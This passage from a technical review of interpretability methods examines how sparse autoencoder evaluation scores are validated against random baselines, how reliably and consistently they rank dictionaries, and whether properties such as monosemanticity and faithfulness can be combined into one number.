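The team also tested SAEs on synthetic activations, where the true features are known. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed an average of about 20 of them to make each example. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. These three could still explain most of the variance because the most common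 8% of features account for more than half of all activity in this setup.

TopK was the exception, recovering 43% of the features in this setting and 99.9% when all features were equally common. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 in the easier setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents. They also conclude that its advantage doesn't carry over to real networks, because frozen versions of TopK remained competitive there. This conclusion doesn't follow, because if these scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, similar scores for frozen and trained TopK are no evidence that trained TopK failed to find them.

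### What the replies rescue

One reply is that a random network still has structure worth finding. If an activation is a sum of sparse features, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same features in new directions. Heap and colleagues found signs in toy networks that random layers preserve such structure and may even make activations sparser. If so, the SAE correctly describes the random network's activations, and autointerp can still test whether a latent has a pattern that words can capture. But a high score still doesn't show that the network learned that pattern.

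Another reply is that two dictionaries with the same mean score may contain very different latents, as the entropy results suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents that reappear when the SAE is retrained from another seed carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the rest mostly respond to rare surface forms of text. This supports the claim that trained SAEs contain some meaningful latents, which Heap and colleagues never disputed. It doesn't help identify those latents by autointerp score alone, because the rankings change so much from draw to draw.

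The most important reply about the frozen SAEs is that training can make good use of a near-random start, so the soft-frozen SAE is better described as partly trained than as random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very strong match. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given feature, but this doesn't rule out a partial match.

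Its encoder is also trained, and autointerp depends only on when a latent fires, so the right baseline for autointerp is the frozen encoder. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's latents averaged 0.90. This answers the objection that autointerp can't distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, and the frozen decoder's low editing score provides a similar defense of causal editing. Probing is harder to defend because it also depends only on when latents fire, yet the frozen encoder keeps 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance, probably because the test picks the best of some 74,000 latents for each concept.

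### Building a random baseline

The part to randomize depends on the claim:

| Claim to test | What to randomize |
|---|---|
| The score reflects something the network learned | all the network's weights |
| It reflects more than the word embeddings | all weights except the embeddings |
| It depends on what one layer learned | that layer only |
| Single neurons are special | the axes, by rotating the activations |
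| The SAE learned when its latents should fire | the SAE's encoder |
| The SAE learned useful directions | the SAE's decoder |

Everything else should stay as close to the original as possible. Random weights should have the same scale as the trained ones, because on several of Heap and colleagues' scores, untrained networks resembled trained networks less than networks with rescaled random weights did. Drawing random directions with the same covariance as real activations raised the explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 for a frozen decoder, but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.11 for a frozen encoder. It is therefore worth trying directions with and without matched covariance and reporting the stronger baseline.

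A random baseline should match an SAE on more than average L0, the mean number of active latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random dictionary that had nearly the same average L0 (123 and 128). But the random dictionary's median L0 was only 50, and 11% of its latents never fired on the sample used to set the threshold. It also used one threshold for all latents, while the SAE had a separate threshold for each. A fairer baseline would use separate thresholds too. The study did follow good practice by fixing in advance how many of its 16 comparisons the SAE had to win for its main claim to stand.

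A random baseline matters most for scores with no obvious chance level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* measured how similar the directions are in two SAEs that differ only in random seed. With limited training, their similarity was within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries, even though the reconstruction error seemed to have leveled off.

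Comparing a trained network with one random network is rarely enough, because scores vary between random networks. If the trained network outscores all of 19 independently randomized ones, the result is only just significant at the 5% level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a randomized network a low bar and suggests also comparing against partly trained networks. A partly trained network has already learned common words and simple grammar, so a higher score for the finished network is better evidence that the score reflects what it learned later.

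## Comparing the rankings that different scores give

Two scores can both pass the checks in the previous section and still rank the same dictionaries differently. The scores may measure one property with a lot of noise, several properties that rise and fall together because of a common cause such as sparsity, or properties that have little to do with one another. A single better score could replace the rest only in the first case.

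### Rank correlation and noise

Researchers usually compare rankings instead of raw scores, because a difference of 0.05 can be large on one score and trivial on another. Suppose two scores rank four dictionaries like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by one score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank by the other | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs. Four dictionaries form six pairs, and the scores agree on which dictionary is better in four of them. They disagree on A and B and on C and D. The correlation is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Spearman's rank correlation uses the differences between the ranks:

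ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is 4 and every difference is 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.60. Both measures run from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's correlation is usually larger for the same data. If the scores are normally distributed, a Kendall correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.44.

Four dictionaries are too few to show much. If the second ranking were random, 9 of its 24 possible orders would still give a Kendall correlation of at least 0.33.

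Noise pulls correlations towards zero. For ordinary correlations, and roughly for rank correlations,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation from the previous section, calculated across dictionaries instead of units. If two scores measure exactly the same property but each has a reliability of 0.5, they will correlate at about 0.5. This assumes their errors are unrelated. If both scores use the same judging model, shared errors can raise the correlation.

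Reliability is lower when the dictionaries are more alike. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, the reliability is 0.80 among dictionaries whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, but only 0.14 when that standard deviation is 0.02. Two scores of the same property would correlate at those same values. A low correlation among similar dictionaries is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure different things.

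### Eight scores on the same dictionaries

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They trained the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and used eight scores:

| Score | What it tests | L0 at which it tends to be best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | whether the model still predicts text well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations | high |
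| Autointerp | whether a description predicts when a latent fires | low |
| Sparse probing | whether one or a few latents identify a concept | moderate |
| Absorption | whether a latent for a general concept fails on some cases that more specific latents cover | high |
| RAVEL | whether an edit can change one fact and preserve others (the causal editing test in the previous section) | high |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it predicts profession | moderate |
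| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the others | high |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge and little else | not stated |

No L0 or dictionary size was best on every score. Larger dictionaries generally had better autointerp scores and recovered more of the loss, but absorption got worse with size in every design, and SCR got worse in most.

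Designers of SAEs had mostly judged their work by how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0. By that standard, the Matryoshka design ranked fifth of seven at an L0 below 100. Yet at the usual values of L0, it ranked first on five of the eight scores: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Its advantage grew with dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that other designs split broad concepts into ever narrower latents as the dictionary grows, whereas the nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE preserve the broad concepts.

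The rankings of other designs also depended on the score. P-anneal did better than Gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered. The standard ReLU design was worst on loss recovered, but large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best results on probing with a single latent.

Many of these comparisons are between SAEs with similar L0, so differences in sparsity can't explain them. The Matryoshka SAEs also led by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption, which is unlikely to be noise. However, their advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think that a model this small may not represent concepts such as professions well enough for the test to work.

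### An audit of the scores

In May 2026, Chanin, one of the researchers behind SAEBench, published an audit of six of its evaluations. One was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5.

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma SAE, changing only the random seed. These results show how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single run of each is enough to tell them apart:

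| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because Chanin estimated s from only five runs, the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s. Averaging three runs of each SAE reduces it to about 2.3s by the same method, though the paper gives 1.6s, which doesn't follow from its formula. For TPP with 50 latents removed, two SAEs have to differ by almost as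 much as the score for the difference to be reliable.

These thresholds cover only the noise in the evaluation. Researchers comparing designs also have to allow for chance variation in training. Chanin tested this by training four versions of the Matryoshka design from three seeds each. The versions differed only in how many nested group sizes each training step used, from one to four. For autointerp, the version accounted for 16% of the variance, the training seed for 11%, and fluctuations between checkpoints of the same run for 72%. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of the 34 measurements. Four of those seven were basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL and sae-probes with one latent and with five.

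#### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also followed four quite different SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Most scores rose, but TPP fell in all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell in two of them even at its default setting of 10.

Chanin treats a decline during training as a sign of a bad score. This assumes that training improves an SAE in every respect, but training optimizes only reconstruction and sparsity. It could in principle make an SAE worse at separating concepts, in which case the score should fall. Testing whether a decline is correct requires SAEs whose true quality is known.

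#### A test with known features

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, covering five designs and seven L0 levels. One measure of true quality was how closely the latents' directions matched those of the features. Another was how well each latent's firing coincided with the presence of its best-matching feature. The table gives Spearman correlations across the 35 SAEs.

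| Score | Correlation with matching directions | Correlation with matching firing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |

SCR with 500 latents removed gives lower scores to SAEs that are better by either measure, so its decline during training is probably due to a flaw in the score. Even at the default setting, SCR scored a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP at its default setting is unrelated to how well the directions match and negatively related to how well the firing matches. Chanin recommends not using either score.

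That weakens the case for the Matryoshka design a little, since SCR and TPP are two of the five scores on which it came first. But Karvonen and colleagues removed 20 latents, and at that setting SCR still correlated positively with matching directions in the artificial data. The other three scores don't depend on how many latents are removed.

In the last row of the table, TPP with 500 latents removed correlates positively with one measure of quality and negatively with the other, so quality has at least two parts even when the true features are known. In most designs, a higher L0 worsens the firing match because latents fire when their features are absent, but the directions match as well as before or slightly better. Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either measure. This is reasonable for checking one score, but two scores that pass may still rank SAEs in opposite orders.

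Autointerp and RAVEL couldn't take this test, because they need real text and a real language model.

#### Agreement between the scores

Chanin measured how well the scores agreed by calculating Spearman correlations between pairs of them. The average correlation was +0.44 among the four very different SAEs and +0.08 among the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. For the Matryoshka SAEs, even the sparse probing rankings from one latent and from ten had a correlation of −0.4.

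Each average comes from only four SAEs, no matter how many pairs of scores it covers. Many of the scores are also variants of one another, such as SCR with different numbers of latents removed, which could make the agreement look better than it is. Noise would also produce the drop from +0.44 to +0.08 if every score measured the same property, because the real differences in the second set are so small.

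Comparing only the scores that give consistent results across training runs is more informative. In all three sets of runs, reconstruction error was lowest for the Matryoshka version with one nested size per step, while the sae-probes score with five latents was best for the version with two. Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain this repeated disagreement, although three repetitions are not many.

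### Autointerp scores and steering

Researchers can also compare a score with success at a practical task, such as steering. Steering adds a latent's direction to a model's activations while it writes, for example to make it write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of L0. They compared each SAE's average autointerp score with its average steering score. A language model gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

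The Kendall correlation between autointerp score and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the higher autointerp score is also better for steering about 65% of the time. This is roughly as strong as Chanin's Spearman correlation of +0.44.

The relationship was strongest in SAEs with few active latents:

| Approximate L0 | Kendall correlation |
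|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers 15 SAEs. With so few, unrelated rankings would give a correlation above 0.37 or below -0.37 about 5% of the time, so only the correlation in the first row is clearly different from zero.

The six rows average 0.17, a little over half the overall correlation. Sparsity may therefore explain part of the overall correlation, by making SAEs both easier to describe and better for steering. But SAEs with the same L0 also differ less from one another, so noise has a larger effect, which would also lower the correlation. The noise could be considerable, since the average steering score was only 0.13 to 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2.

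Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. They amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in the likeliest next words. Using the latents that caused large changes raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report that steering scores no longer correlate with interpretability among these latents (Kendall correlation of −0.07).

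However, this figure relates an SAE's autointerp score to its percentage gain from selecting latents, not to its steering score after the selection. Suppose selection raises the steering score from 0.10 to 0.25 for an SAE with a low autointerp score, and from 0.20 to 0.40 for one with a high autointerp score. The second SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100%, compared with 150% for the first. A correlation near zero with the gain is therefore compatible with a positive correlation between autointerp score and steering score after selection. The autointerp scores were also averages for each whole SAE, so the comparison can't show whether the best latents for steering are hard to describe.

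### Sparsity as a common cause

The appendix to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a larger correlation study, by Zhang and Wang, of 246 SAEs from SAEBench. Loss recovered and autointerp had a Spearman correlation of −0.66 overall and −0.88 among the smallest dictionaries. Noise can weaken a positive correlation, but it can't turn it into a strong negative one across 246 SAEs, so these two scores can't both be noisy measures of the same property.

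RAVEL correlated with loss recovered at +0.97, and TPP at +0.77. Zhang and Wang explain that an SAE has to capture a concept before anyone can edit or remove it, so reconstruction is mostly what limits scores on both tests. Unlearning had the opposite pattern, correlating at −0.56 with loss recovered and +0.49 with autointerp.

Sparsity could explain much of this. The SAEs differed greatly in L0, and the analysis controlled for model and dictionary size but not L0. Karvonen and colleagues had found that a higher L0 improves loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP, while a lower L0 often makes the latents easier for people to interpret. If L0 varies enough, the first three scores will rise together as autointerp falls, even if they have no other connection.

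The correlation between two scores can therefore change sign depending on what varies among the SAEs:

| What increases | Loss recovered | Autointerp |
|---|---|---|
| Training | rises | rises |
| Number of latents in the dictionary | rises | rises |
| Number of latents active per input | rises | often falls |

The first row comes from Chanin and the other rows from Karvonen and colleagues. Comparing SAEs at different stages of training suggests that reconstruction and autointerp go together, while comparing SAEs with different L0 suggests that they conflict. The second row is less certain because van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger dictionaries had lower autointerp scores.

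Benchmarks can also agree because their designers adjusted them to agree. *CE-Bench* (2025) scores latents by comparing their activations on contrasting texts. The score was negatively correlated with the paper's measure of sparsity, so the designers subtracted a multiple of that measure, choosing the multiple that made the score agree best with existing methods. Agreement between the adjusted score and those methods is therefore not independent evidence that they measure the same property.

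### One property or several

One of Chanin's control experiments distinguishes between the scores without using correlations. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so each latent fired exactly as before but added another latent's direction.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 |

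Probing and autointerp don't use the directions, so their scores stay the same, but RAVEL and SCR scores fall sharply. An SAE can therefore have an excellent autointerp score and be useless for editing.

Nobody would use a shuffled SAE, so the two kinds of score could still agree on SAEs that people do use. The Matryoshka SAEs are better evidence on this question, because they are ordinary trained SAEs and their ranking changes from score to score at similar L0.

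Social scientists commonly test whether several scores measure the same property by checking whether they agree with one another, and agree less with measures of other properties. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this test to 56 benchmarks of AI capability and safety, using 53 models. When they distinguished three scoring formats, such as multiple choice, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

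The SAE scores also do badly on the same test, because two scores with the same label may agree less than two with different labels. Karvonen and colleagues label RAVEL, TPP and unlearning as measures of how well an SAE separates concepts. In Zhang and Wang's data, RAVEL and TPP agree closely with loss recovered, which has a different label, while unlearning tends to rank SAEs in the opposite order.

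The same problem appears in vision. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted autointerp to images by having a language model describe small patches of each picture. They compared it with six established measures, including L0, reconstruction and the MonoSemanticity score, and reported that the six correlated neither with one another nor with autointerp. The MonoSemanticity score and the new autointerp score had each passed a test with human participants, so two scores that agree with people can still disagree with each other. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the autointerp score was a simulation score, a type that gave inconsistent results when repeated on text.

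More data doesn't always remove such disagreements. Researchers in a neighbouring field score how well a network has separated the factors that generated its data, such as an object's colour and position. Earlier work had found that these scores rank methods differently. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested three common scores on artificial networks with known factors. When the factors were strongly correlated, one score reached as high as 0.97 even though the network had mixed them. Another score was too low when factors were correlated, but was perfect for a network that had lost nine of ten factors. They attribute these errors to assumptions built into each score, so the errors would remain even with unlimited data.

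The evidence on SAEs is hard to reconcile with the scores all being noisy measures of one property. The shuffled decoder, the −0.66 correlation between loss recovered and autointerp, and the Matryoshka result all count against that explanation. The moderate positive correlations, +0.44 in Chanin's audit and 0.298 for steering, fit it, but they also fit several properties with a common cause. Chanin's +0.08 correlation fits all three explanations, because it comes from four SAEs that the scores can barely distinguish.

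Some pairs of scores probably measure independent properties, while others measure properties linked by a common cause, though this is harder to establish. Sparsity seems to link loss recovered, RAVEL, TPP and autointerp, but the Matryoshka result shows that some differences remain when L0 is similar.

A study could settle more of this by comparing many SAEs with the same L0, dictionary size and amount of training, and measuring how reliable each score is on those SAEs. The researchers could then correct for noise by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. A correlation of 0.30 between scores with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 would become 0.55, well short of the 1.0 expected from two measures of one property. Chanin's four Matryoshka versions come closest to this design, but the study would need dozens of SAEs.

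## Whether the properties can be combined into one number

Scores that measure different properties can still be combined into one number, just as a cost-of-living index combines the prices of different goods. How useful that number is depends on what connects the scores.

### A common cause or a sum of parts

Temperature affects the height of a mercury column, the resistance of a wire and the pressure of a gas in a sealed flask. If thermometers based on these three effects disagree, at least one is inaccurate, and averaging them usually reduces the error. Leaving one out doesn't change what the others measure.

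A cost-of-living index is different because it is made up of rent, food and transport, and their prices need not move together. If rent rises while food gets cheaper, neither price is wrong. Leaving out rent changes what the index measures, and the weights depend on whose spending it represents.

The strong negative correlation between loss recovered and autointerp, described in the previous section, counts against treating interpretability as a single quantity, like temperature, and averaging the scores. Desai and colleagues use a more direct test on pairs of AI benchmarks. They fit one statistical model that gives each AI system a single ability for both benchmarks, and another that gives it a separate ability for each. They then check which model better predicts answers left out of the fit. If the model with separate abilities predicts no better, one trait is enough for that pair. Interpretability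 researchers could adapt the test by using concepts in place of questions and SAEs in place of AI systems. Even if one trait were enough, though, it might be sparsity rather than interpretability.

### Description length

One way to avoid choosing weights is to express everything in the same unit. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use bits. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activations. Among SAEs that rebuild them to within a fixed error, the best is the one with the shortest message. For each token, the message needs at most about

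L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

where D is the number of latents in the dictionary. Stating one activation takes B bits, and saying which latent it belongs to takes log₂ D bits. For an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per activation, this gives 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

The formula penalizes large dictionaries as well as high L0. Suppose three SAEs have the same reconstruction error:

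| L0 | Latents in the dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,096 | 100 × (7 + 12) = 1,900 |
| 60 | 65,536 | 60 × (7 + 16) = 1,380 |
| 55 | 16,777,216 | 55 × (7 + 24) = 1,705 |

The last SAE is the sparsest, but the second has the shortest message. The paper's extreme case is a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1. The paper gives its message length as 13,993 bits, which is 7 multiplied by log₂ D (1,999), but the formula adds them, giving 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE's advantage is therefore much smaller than it appears. The SAE also loses 7% of the variance, all of which this dictionary keeps.

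Researchers can also use description length to decide whether to give a combination of concepts its own latent. If a latent is either on or off, and is on with probability p, recording its state takes an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Suppose two concepts each appear in 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each concept, or add a third that fires when both appear, so that the other two fire only when their concept appears alone.

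| Inputs with both concepts | L0 with two latents | L0 with three | Bits with two | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

L0 favours the third latent in both cases. Description length favours it only when the concepts usually appear together.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits by comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. In the SAE with the shortest description, the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The latents of sparser SAEs looked like whole digits from the data set, and those of denser ones looked like small fragments. The researchers hope description length might replace human ratings, but the experiment doesn't show that it could, because they judged the latents by eye.

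Their calculation also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder, because it is sent only once and its size becomes negligible as the amount of data grows. For the GPT-2 SAE, the decoder contains 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. That adds 154 bits per token when spread over a million tokens, but 1,536 when spread over 100,000, which is more than the message itself.

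A short message can be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity, that understanding several latents together should be no harder than understanding each one separately. Even this doesn't guarantee monosemanticity, because a latent that fires on five unrelated concepts takes as many bits to encode as one that fires equally often, and equally strongly, on a single concept.

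A single number would also need to convert the remaining error into bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a formula that does this:

log₂(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here means the probability the explanation assigns to the observed data. Under the formula, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise the result. The formula looks attractive as an overall score because both terms can be measured in bits and nobody has to choose a weight.

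An explanation's length and its error can be added together in bits, but the amount of data then determines how much the error counts. Suppose one explanation takes 1,000 bits to state and leaves an error of 0.5 bits per output, while another takes 5,000 bits and leaves 0.1. At 10,000 outputs, both total 6,000 bits. The simpler explanation has the lower total on any smaller sample, and the more accurate one has the lower total on any larger sample. The number of bits needed to state an explanation also depends on the language it is written in and on what the reader already knows.

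### Proof length

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by what it helps them prove about a model. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

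The team then devised 102 ways to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. The simplest runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which requires no understanding of the model. The others use the explanation to skip most of this work, and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, much like a worst-case ablation. The table shows five of these methods, with averages over all 151 models. The number of unexplained dimensions is how many values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right.

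| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The number of operations in the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than 5 points of accuracy. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic proof but loses another 25 points.

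In general, shorter proofs left fewer dimensions unexplained. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. The more faithful this assumption was to a particular model, the higher the accuracy the team could usually prove, even with proofs of the same length. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, faithfulness accounted for 41% of the variation in provable accuracy.

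The method therefore connects compactness and faithfulness more closely than any score in earlier sections, but it still produces two numbers, the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. Those numbers also depend on the skill of the person writing the proof. Without one algebraic trick for bounding sums, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 0.349, although its length and number of unexplained dimensions stay about the same.

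Small approximation errors limit the method. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices that determine attention, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, some models will have no short proof even if people understand them well, and a long proof will not be evidence of poor understanding. The transformers they studied also had only one layer and no MLPs, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe extending the method to much larger models as an open problem.

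### A formal definition

*The Standard Interpretable Model* defines interpretability for a particular user, who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time. It has three premises:

- The model uses each concept in the same sense as the user.
- The model's output depends only on those concepts.
- The model combines the concepts only in ways that the user can follow.

Each premise becomes a mathematical condition, with a measure of how badly a model violates it. For example, if the user considers one apple larger than another, the model must give that apple a higher value for "size". And a change to the input that leaves every concept the same must not change the output.

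A model that meets all the conditions exactly is interpretable for that user, so nobody has to weigh one premise against another. Models that fall short are harder to compare because each has three separate violation scores. The paper's training objective adds these scores to the prediction error, each with its own multiplier. But the multipliers are meant to push the violations towards zero, and they don't represent how much each premise matters to the user.

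The paper's experiments with small language models show that the scores can conflict. A model that could also use information outside its concepts to make predictions identified the concepts slightly more accurately than a model restricted to them. But it relied on the concepts less, since changing one had only about a third as much effect on its output as on the restricted model's.

The definition also helps little in choosing between SAEs. According to the paper, SAEs, circuits and other methods that analyse a model after training all fail the last two conditions, because the model can still use any information in its activations. A different set of premises might distinguish between them. The paper compares changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which yields a different but equally consistent geometry.

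### The case for several properties

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* sets one objective for an SAE, which is that its latents should serve as basic units for explaining a model's outputs. Zhang and Wang derive five criteria from it and measure each separately:

| Criterion | Requirement | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | no concept has more than one latent | similarity of decoder directions |
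| Completeness | every concept has a latent | reconstruction error |
| Monosemanticity | no latent has more than one concept | the DAME ranking test |
| No dead units | every latent represents something | how often each latent fires |
| Sparsity | few latents are active on any one input | L0 |

All the properties except sparsity follow from requiring a one-to-one match between concepts and latents. If a layer represents 10,000 concepts, a dictionary of 8,000 latents has to omit some concepts or put several in one latent. A dictionary of 12,000 latents has to contain duplicates or dead latents. Sparsity is a separate requirement because even a perfect match could leave thousands of latents active at once, too many for anyone to read.

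Zhang and Wang consider every criterion necessary, which is a reason not to average the scores. A dictionary whose only latent fires on the word "dog" meets all five criteria except completeness. If each criterion is scored 0 or 1, the dictionary averages 0.8, although it explains almost nothing. Multiplying the scores gives 0, which is more sensible, but a product of graded scores still depends on where each scale has its zero.

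Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a longer list of explanatory virtues, taken from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. Besides accuracy and simplicity, the list includes fruitfulness, the probability an explanation assigns to data that nobody had when it was proposed. Co-explanation, another virtue, measures how well an explanation connects different observations. Suppose an explanation gives each of two events a probability of 0.5, and also gives 0.5 to both happening together. Unrelated events would happen together with a probability of only 0.25, so the co-explanation is log₂(0.5 / 0.25), or 1 bit. They judge that circuits do well on accuracy but poorly on co-explanation, because researchers usually study circuits one at a time.

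They regard the virtues as signs that an explanation is true, which would make truth a common cause of the virtues, as temperature is of the readings on different thermometers. But they accept that accuracy and simplicity can conflict. They also list three kinds of simplicity that may rank explanations differently: the number of entities, the number of bits and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They grade each method separately on each virtue and don't add up the grades.

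Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose finding the properties from data instead of deciding on them in advance. They imagine a table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell records how well people did the task with that method, such as how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. They would then use matrix factorization to look for a few underlying dimensions that account for the table.

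If methods differed only in how much they had of one quality, and more of it always helped, the same method would rank first for every task. If a short list of rules worked better than a detailed circuit for a bedside decision but worse for a week-long audit, no such quality could explain both results. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the relevant differences between tasks include the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user wants to understand one decision or the whole model. For instance, a clinician may prefer a larger model that confirms known facts, while a hospital ethicist may care more about whether the model makes decisions ethically.

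They acknowledge that building the table would take a lot of resources, because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. Someone would also have to work out what each dimension meant. Until then, their list of dimensions is a set of hypotheses, which they suggest testing in less demanding experiments with simplified tasks.

Interpretability depends on the audience and purpose, but a single number could still measure it for one audience with one purpose. For doctors diagnosing pneumonia, the share of correct diagnoses may be all that matters, in which case the best explanation for them is the one that raises that share most. This is probably the strongest argument for using one number. But that number wouldn't show which explanation is best for an auditor.

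### How weights decide the ranking

Without such a measure of success, combining the properties into one score requires weighting them. Suppose dictionary A scores 0.9 for monosemanticity and 0.5 for faithfulness, while B scores 0.6 and 0.7.

| Weights for monosemanticity and faithfulness | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

A wins if monosemanticity has a weight above 0.4, and B wins if it has less.

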